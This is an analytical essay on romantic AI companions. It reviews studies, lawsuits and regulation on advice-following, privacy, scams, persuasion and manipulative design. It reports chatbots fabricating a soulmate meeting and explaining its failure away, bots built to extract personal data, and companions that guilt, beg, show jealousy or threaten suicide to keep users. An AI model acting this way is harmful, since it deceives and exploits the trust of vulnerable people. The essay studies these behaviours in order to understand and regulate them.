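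Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" when people give a machine's advice less weight than the same advice from a person, and "algorithm appreciation" when they give it more. Researchers have found both, depending on the task and the people.

The book and the article are compatible if the penalty applies when people see an AI as a machine and fades when they see it as a partner. Shank says the value of AI advice depends partly on how much the AI knows about the user, and a companion of two years may know a great deal. He also doesn't think the penalty is always a mistake, since people may have good reasons to prefer a human.

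But recent experiments suggest that the penalty can disappear without any romance. In Jones and colleagues' final experiment, participants went along with AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study talked to a chatbot about relationships for five days, and afterwards they were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Relationships are the sort of personal subject on which Shank expected people to prefer humans.

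These studies don't quite refute the book, because the AI and the humans didn't give the same advice. In the donation experiment, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote about 65. People may have preferred the adviser who made more effort. To measure the penalty, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its stated source.

An experiment on whether intimacy reverses the penalty could use a standard method from research on advice. Each participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of the advice is the change in their estimate divided by the difference between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half.

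Participants in ongoing AI romances would answer personal but low-stakes questions, such as how much to spend on a holiday. Researchers would randomly present the same advice as coming from the participant's AI partner, an unfamiliar AI, a close friend or a stranger. The machine penalty would appear if participants gave the unfamiliar AI's advice less weight than the stranger's, and intimacy would have reversed that penalty if they gave their AI partner's advice more weight than the close friend's.

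A study should include some bad advice, because trusting a partner who gives good advice is not a mistake. The result would be worrying if people gave their AI partner's bad advice as much weight as its good advice. Researchers would also need to test people before they became attached, since those who fall in love with an AI may have trusted machines more to begin with.

### Micky Small's soulmate

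In an NPR report, *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, Bond (2026) described a woman who followed an AI's false advice. Micky Small, a 53-year-old screenwriter in California, was using ChatGPT to work on her scripts. In spring 2025 it started telling her that she had lived many lives. Small already believed in past lives, but she says she never asked it to play a role, and that she repeatedly asked whether what it said was real and it always said yes. Soon she was talking to it for more than ten hours a day.

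ChatGPT, which had named itself Solara, told Small she would meet her soulmate at a nature preserve by the sea on 27 April, just before sunset. When she scouted the place beforehand and couldn't find the bench it had described, ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She dressed up and waited in the cold, but nobody came. ChatGPT apologised in its ordinary voice, then went back to speaking as Solara and said the soulmate wasn't ready. It gave her a second date, 24 May at 3:14 p.m., at a Los Angeles bookstore. Small went, but nobody came that time either, and she stopped believing it.

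This wasn't an AI romance in the strict sense, because the promised lover was human, but it had most of the elements in Shank's argument: long conversations, trust, fabrication and a story that suited her hopes. It also complicates the finding that feedback protects people. The empty beach was very clear feedback, but the chatbot explained it away, which nobody did for the participants who saw the correct answers to their physics questions.

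Small now moderates an online support group for people with similar experiences. She still uses chatbots, but when she feels drawn in, she makes them return to what she calls "assistant mode". She had been using GPT-4o, the model also used in the UK advice trial and the three-week sycophancy trial. OpenAI retired it in February 2026, and newer systems may behave differently, although ChatGPT-5.5 was still highly agreeable in the donation experiment.

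### The deaths and the lawsuits

The press release referred to "at least two people" who had killed themselves after advice from a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, the boy in Shank's talk, died in February 2024. His exchange with the Character.AI companion is well documented. His family's lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was about whether that exchange caused his death, which no court has decided.

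On 20 May 2025, a judge let the case go ahead, and the parties later settled. At that stage, a judge considers whether the claims could succeed in law, not whether they are true. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a review of court records published on an app maker's website, calls this the only substantive ruling in any chatbot-harm case examined. Moen writes that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury.

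The settled Character.AI cases ended in dismissals in October 2026. The company filed for bankruptcy the same month and planned to sell some assets to Disney for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Neither the dismissals nor the bankruptcy is a finding of fault. Companies settle for many reasons, and Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI had serious revenue problems as well as lawsuits.

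Most of the newer cases are against OpenAI. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Florida and other states have also sued. OpenAI told NPR that the cases were "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and that it trains its models to respond with care to people in distress.

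In the lawsuit that best fits the idea of following bad advice, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The case doesn't involve love or suicide, so if the allegation is true, a person can trust a chatbot with her life without being in love with it.

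It is hard to show that a chatbot caused a suicide. Suicide usually has several causes, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in despair. More than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, so some of them would die by suicide after talking to it even if it had no effect on anyone. Chat records can show what the AI wrote, but not what the person would have done without it. Nobody has counted the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, and they don't appear in lawsuits.

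The cases also involve different kinds of failure. A chatbot might encourage someone to die, fail to direct them to help, or become so important to them that they withdraw from everybody else. Only the first is clearly harmful advice. The families may still be right, and encouraging a suicidal person to die would be a grave failure whether or not it changed the outcome. But no one can work out from these deaths how large the risk is.

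### Warning signs

Shank proposes adapting the tools used to spot addiction, suicidal thoughts and abusive relationships. The idea is appealing because each kind of tool would screen for a different problem. Questions about addiction might have identified Small's ten-hour days. Questions about suicidal thoughts would matter whatever the role of the AI. Questions about abuse would cover whether a partner cuts someone off from friends or makes them afraid to leave.

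Abuse checklists may fit sycophantic AI companions least well, because they are designed to identify partners who criticise and control. A companion that agrees with everything the user says might pass easily. It would be useful to also ask users when the AI last disagreed with them about something important. In the donation experiment, people who found their adviser more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, so users may not see constant agreement as a warning sign.

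The signs other people can observe are ambiguous too. CU Anschutz's *What do parents need to know about AI character chatbots* advises parents to look out for a child who is distant, drops friends and activities, and spends more time alone. That is sensible advice, but these are also signs of depression, and quite a few ordinary teenagers behave this way.

Software could look for signs of one-sided emotional bonds in conversations with chatbots. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a system that could sometimes flag these bonds from the user's first message. The researchers tested it on synthetic conversations, though, and found that it could confuse such bonds with ordinary sycophancy when set to flag more freely.

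Lindahl (2026) reported in November, in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is looking for signs that a relationship is becoming dangerous by reading court documents and simulating conversations between chatbots and artificial users. Court documents are a sensible place to start because private chats are hard to obtain, but these documents mostly cover relationships that ended badly. To learn which signs predict harm, the team would also need to know how often the same signs appear in relationships that turn out fine.

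Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is in serious danger, and a test flags 90% of those users and 5% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than one in 50 of those flagged would be in serious danger.

That would be acceptable if the response were a gentle question or an offer of someone to talk to, but it would be a poor basis for cutting people off from their companions, especially since some Replika users grieved when the company merely changed theirs. The Carnegie Mellon team is considering milder measures, such as alerting the user or changing how the chatbot responds.

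## Can an AI partner be used against the person who loves it?

In the press release, Shank said an AI partner that wins a person's trust while serving other people's interests is like "a secret agent on the inside". Exploitation requires someone to benefit, whereas a flattering chatbot can give bad advice by accident without anyone benefiting.

The company that runs an AI partner could use it against the user, and so could a criminal outside the company. The company already stores the conversations, writes the partner's instructions and takes the user's money, while a criminal has to steal the conversations, buy them or build a partner from scratch. But the company has subscribers and a reputation to lose, so it has more reason to keep a user paying than to ruin them.

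### What people tell an AI partner

Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 adults who had been in a romance with an AI. All 17 said they had shared more as they grew closer to it. Thirteen had disclosed personal details, which across the group included sexual experiences, traumatic memories, finances and medical conditions. One woman who had first asked ChatGPT for workout advice later held a marriage ceremony with it and ordered engraved rings, which she is afraid to wear around her husband. Anyone who obtained those chats could blackmail her.

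Some of the AIs encouraged people to share. Another woman wanted to send her AI partner a photo but was worried about privacy. It told her it wouldn't store the picture, so she sent one. But the chatbot couldn't guarantee that, because it doesn't control what the company's servers keep. A third participant's chatbot told him not to send pictures of his face, so AI partners don't always coax people into sharing.

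Eleven participants worried that their conversations might be exposed, and nine took care to hide their own or other people's identities. But several felt safer with an AI than with a person, because people gossip and pass on screenshots. One man said his AI would never use his secrets for its own purposes, as a human partner might. He may be right about the AI, but the company can also read what he writes. Another participant knew the relationship meant giving up privacy and said, "I'm gonna choose her over privacy every single day."

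Eight of the 17 had fallen for characters on public platforms. Other users made many of these characters and can withdraw or sell them. One woman wrote a farewell story for her partner after learning that its creator had sold it. Whoever buys such a character presumably gains some control over how it treats the people who already love it.

### Getting secrets out of people

Chatbots can get people to disclose personal information even without a romance. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which 502 people each chatted with one of 12 chatbots. The researchers had instructed nine of the chatbots to gather personal information, but told participants this only afterwards. More than 90% of the people who talked to those nine disclosed some. Only 24% of people disclosed any on a form that offered a more personalised chat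 in return.

The chatbots that asked directly got the most data, but people found them intrusive and often lied to them. Chatbots with a reciprocal style got less data than these but far more than ordinary chatbots, and people trusted them as much as the ordinary ones. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a chatbot that asked directly or stressed the benefits of sharing, and only four to a reciprocal one.

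This matters for AI romance because lovers' conversations tend to be reciprocal. One of Ma and colleagues' participants told his AI his first name, age and country after it had talked at length about itself. But the experiment involved a single short chat with an unfamiliar bot, and people most often gave their age, hobbies and country, which would be more useful to an advertiser than to a blackmailer. The interviews are better evidence that people in love also share details a blackmailer could use.

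Companies can profit from what users tell an AI partner without hacking anyone. Muldoon and Parke (2025) write in *Cruel companionship* that more than 90% of the 11 romantic chatbots in a 2024 Mozilla Foundation review sold user data to third parties. One collected information about sexual health and prescribed medication. Reviews like this usually rely heavily on privacy policies, which set out what a company allows itself to do, so the share that actually sells intimate data may be lower.

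### Fraud

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals pose as a lover or friend for weeks and then steer the victim into fake investments. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, mostly low-level workers who had been trafficked into them. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate messages, polish their tone and draft replies.

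In one scam operation in Myanmar, 87% of the about 300 staff did the early work of finding victims and winning their trust, which is largely scripted chat. A language model could do much of this. But the researchers heard of no scam that AI ran from start to finish, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could win trust in this way. Twenty-two people spent a week texting two partners. They believed both were human, but one was an AI. The conversations were friendly rather than romantic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

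The gap is large, but the sample is tiny. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they and the AI recommended different apps. Experienced scammers might have done better. The participants clearly enjoyed the AI's company, though. They sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages, and one called it "almost addictive".

The victims of these scams think they are dealing with a person, whereas someone in an AI romance usually knows the partner is a machine and would be deceived only about whose interests it serves. To defraud them, a criminal would have to take over an AI companion or launch one, which seems feasible. Zouinar said in Orange's *The perilous charms of relational AIs* that it wouldn't surprise him if malicious actors built AIs to make users dependent on them. But we can't judge from Gressel and colleagues' experiment how well this would work, because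 the AI's success may have depended on people believing it was human.

### Opinions and purchases

According to the press release, relational AI could also sway people's opinions more effectively than social media bots or partisan news. This prediction combines the ideas that conversation persuades better than broadcasting and that people are easier to persuade when they love the speaker.

The evidence on conversation is mixed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes an experiment on immigration policy with 5,198 people. Compared with a placebo, talking to a chatbot moved people's attitudes by 0.363 points on the researchers' scale. For human persuasion, the researchers used a video that had worked well in earlier research, and it moved attitudes by 0.349 points. Five weeks later, the effects had shrunk to 0.206 and 0.196. The differences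 between the two methods are far too small to show that either was better.

Later work puts AI further ahead. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with skilled people who could also answer back, and the AI was more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on what people did, not just on what they said they believed. So an AI can be very persuasive, but outperforming a human expert in a text conversation doesn't show that it would sway someone more than a news channel they have watched for twenty years.

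An AI partner's main advantage in persuading someone may be that it already has their attention. Someone in an AI romance comes back every evening, while a political campaign has to get people to start a conversation and stay in it, which is hard outside a paid experiment.

But a companion that users like because it agrees with them can't easily argue against their views. They would probably notice if it started campaigning for a party they dislike. In the donation experiment, ChatGPT moved towards the views of the person it was advising. A companion could more easily push users further in a direction they already lean, or influence them on matters where they have no opinion, such as which mattress to buy.

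This makes purchases a more likely target than votes. Shank told Orange that relational AIs could be used "to prompt targeted purchases". One of Ma and colleagues' participants had seen people in his online community link their AI companions to shopping accounts so the companions could choose presents for them with the users' own money. Another noticed shopping recommendations that echoed her recent chats, which could mean the app was sharing her data or could be coincidence.

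### Partners that won't say goodbye

The best evidence of exploitation concerns efforts to keep people in the app, which are more mundane than fraud or propaganda. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. They checked each reply to the goodbye for emotional manipulation, such as guilt, pressure to answer or a hint that the user would miss something.

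On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. None of the 200 replies were manipulative on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and is run by a public benefit corporation. These results bear directly on romance because De Freitas had earlier found that about half of Replika users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

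In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes and said goodbye when the researchers told them to. The bot then gave one of six replies, and participants could leave or keep chatting.

| Bot's reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| It needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
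| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user owes it an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase in engagement of "up to 14×", which is less dramatic than it sounds because people who got an ordinary farewell did almost nothing afterwards. Even the most effective reply extended the conversation by only about 80 seconds. Some people stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment, and others wrote back in anger or out of politeness. One person politely offered to talk again after eight that evening, even though the bot had grabbed them by the arm in the chat.

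These people had known the bot for 15 minutes. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) describes the experience of people in love with a bot. Its 16 participants match those of "The Arc of Artificial Romance" in age, platform and length of relationship, so the two papers draw on the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Chen and Hiniker's participants described companions that ended almost every message with a question, asked for constant reassurance and resisted break-ups. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When another visited her human boyfriend's city, her AI sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. A third had an AI boyfriend who blocked her when they argued, so she had to win him back. Arguments quickly used up her daily allowance of free messages, and she then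 had to pay for more.

Designers call a feature a "deceptive pattern" if it steers users towards something that benefits the product and harms the user, such as a countdown timer that hurries people into buying. Chen and Hiniker propose a new class, relationship-based deceptive patterns, which exploit people's urge to build and look after relationships. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues list seven: baiting users into arguments, isolating them from other people, manufacturing intimacy, endless coaxing, soliciting care, excessive validation and gaslighting. Some of their examples clearly come from the same interviews, but they also studied the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults. Endless coaxing also appeared in ordinary use, with chatbots offering more and more ways to cook potatoes.

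Hiniker and colleagues explain how a company could make money from each pattern. For example, a companion that says it is lonely could create demand for virtual gifts. Much of this is about what companies might do, and the arguments that ran into a paywall are the clearest case in which a user actually paid.

Muldoon and Parke argue that the business model is the problem. Companion apps sell intimacy to lonely people, and a lonely person who becomes dependent is worth more to the company than one who makes friends and cancels the subscription. They call this the "engagement–wellbeing paradox". Their argument is theoretical, and they accept that the company's interests and the user's can overlap. They leave out general-purpose chatbots because the companies behind those have different incentives, but most companion users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT.

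The incentive to manipulate users has limits. In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it, especially when the bot was needy or coercive. A company that thinks about the longer term might therefore decide to avoid them.

It is also hard to tell whether anyone designed the clinginess. Chen and Hiniker write that companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users", but they studied what companions wrote, not how companies built them. In their most disturbing case, a companion threatened to kill himself if the participant left. Another user had created that character, basing him on a mentally ill man in a novel. The company could and should have prevented the threat, but it probably didn't plan it. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce jealous lovers without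 being instructed to. Still, Flourish's clean record suggests that companies can avoid manipulative goodbyes.

### Can anyone regulate a private conversation?

Regulators could catch some manipulation by AI partners without access to private conversations, though the press release warned that this privacy would make regulation hard. Without reading anybody's chats, De Freitas and colleagues caught five apps manipulating people, and a regulator could repeat their test every month. The test would reveal how an app treats new users by default, but it could miss a companion that becomes possessive after a year or recommends a product only to people who seem sad. To find such cases, officials would need the company's internal instructions and records.

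China has gone furthest in regulating the relationship itself. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*, reported in July that new rules there aim to curb "emotional dependence" on chatbots. The rules ban minors from having relationships with AI and require companies to warn a user's emergency contact if the user seems to be in a mental crisis. Officials can check whether an app lets children in, but dependence is much harder to observe. One of the government's main motives is the falling birth rate, so the rules target "invasive suitors" more than exploitation.

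The duty to spot a crisis requires a company to monitor what people confide. Monitoring might save lives, but it also gives the company, and potentially the state, a reason to look more closely at intimate conversations. One of Ma and colleagues' Chinese participants already feared that someone would report her for expressing political dissatisfaction to an AI.

American states have mostly chosen duties that are easier to check. New York's companion law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. An official can verify the reminders with a test account and compare the figures from year to year. Neither the reminders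 nor the figures would reveal whether a companion was steering someone's spending, and people in an AI romance usually already know their partner isn't human.

European privacy law regulates how companies handle users' data, not the relationship between a user and an AI companion. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for failings that included inadequate legal grounds for processing users' data and a lack of age checks. The regulator could establish both from the company's documents and sign-up process. Privacy law is therefore quite well suited to stopping companies from selling users' secrets, but a company could comply with it fully and still run a companion that begs people not to leave.

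Rules against ordinary romance fraud don't fit AI partners well either. Britain's 2023 Online Fraud Charter calls on platforms to warn users about suspicious messages from unknown accounts. Meta, for example, is testing alerts for friend requests from accounts with few mutual friends or an unexpected location. An AI partner that someone has chosen and pays for would trigger none of these warnings. Scanning the messages may not help, since building trust looks like friendliness until somebody asks for money, and the three commercial safety filters that Gressel and colleagues tried on romance-baiting conversations flagged none of them.

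A better precedent may be the American case against Match Group, which owns dating services. Chen and Hiniker recount that the company used messages about supposed admirers to get people to subscribe. They say it is now under a permanent order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires simpler cancellation. The Federal Trade Commission could pursue the case because the company's messages led to a payment. Investigators could look for the same link between messages and payments in a companion app, for example by checking whether arguments become more common just before users reach their message limit.

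### Helping people leave

Shank proposed counselling for people with manipulative AI partners. This sounds more like the support people get when they leave an abusive partner than like couples' therapy, the comparison Orange's writer made.

Some of the relationships that Chen and Hiniker describe would be familiar to a counsellor. The companion who threatened suicide had earlier insulted the participant and told her to change her dress before a party. She left him and is now afraid to try another AI relationship. An AI can't follow someone home, which makes leaving safer, but there can be practical difficulties. One of Ma and colleagues' participants deleted her account with a companion app but kept getting text messages from it. Another could erase his chat history only by deleting the character. People may therefore have to delete a partner to protect their secrets, though most of those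 interviewed wanted to keep a record of the relationship.

Counselling can help only with manipulation the user can notice. A user can easily describe a jealous scene to a counsellor, but may mistake a paid product recommendation for a thoughtful suggestion. Counsellors would also need to avoid assuming every AI romance is abusive, or people who are happy in theirs will stay away.

Some people may still avoid counselling. When Ma and colleagues were recruiting for their study, several people asked their AI partners whether to take part and then declined. Two participants said their partners had encouraged them to take part. People may well ask their AI partners whether to see a counsellor, too.
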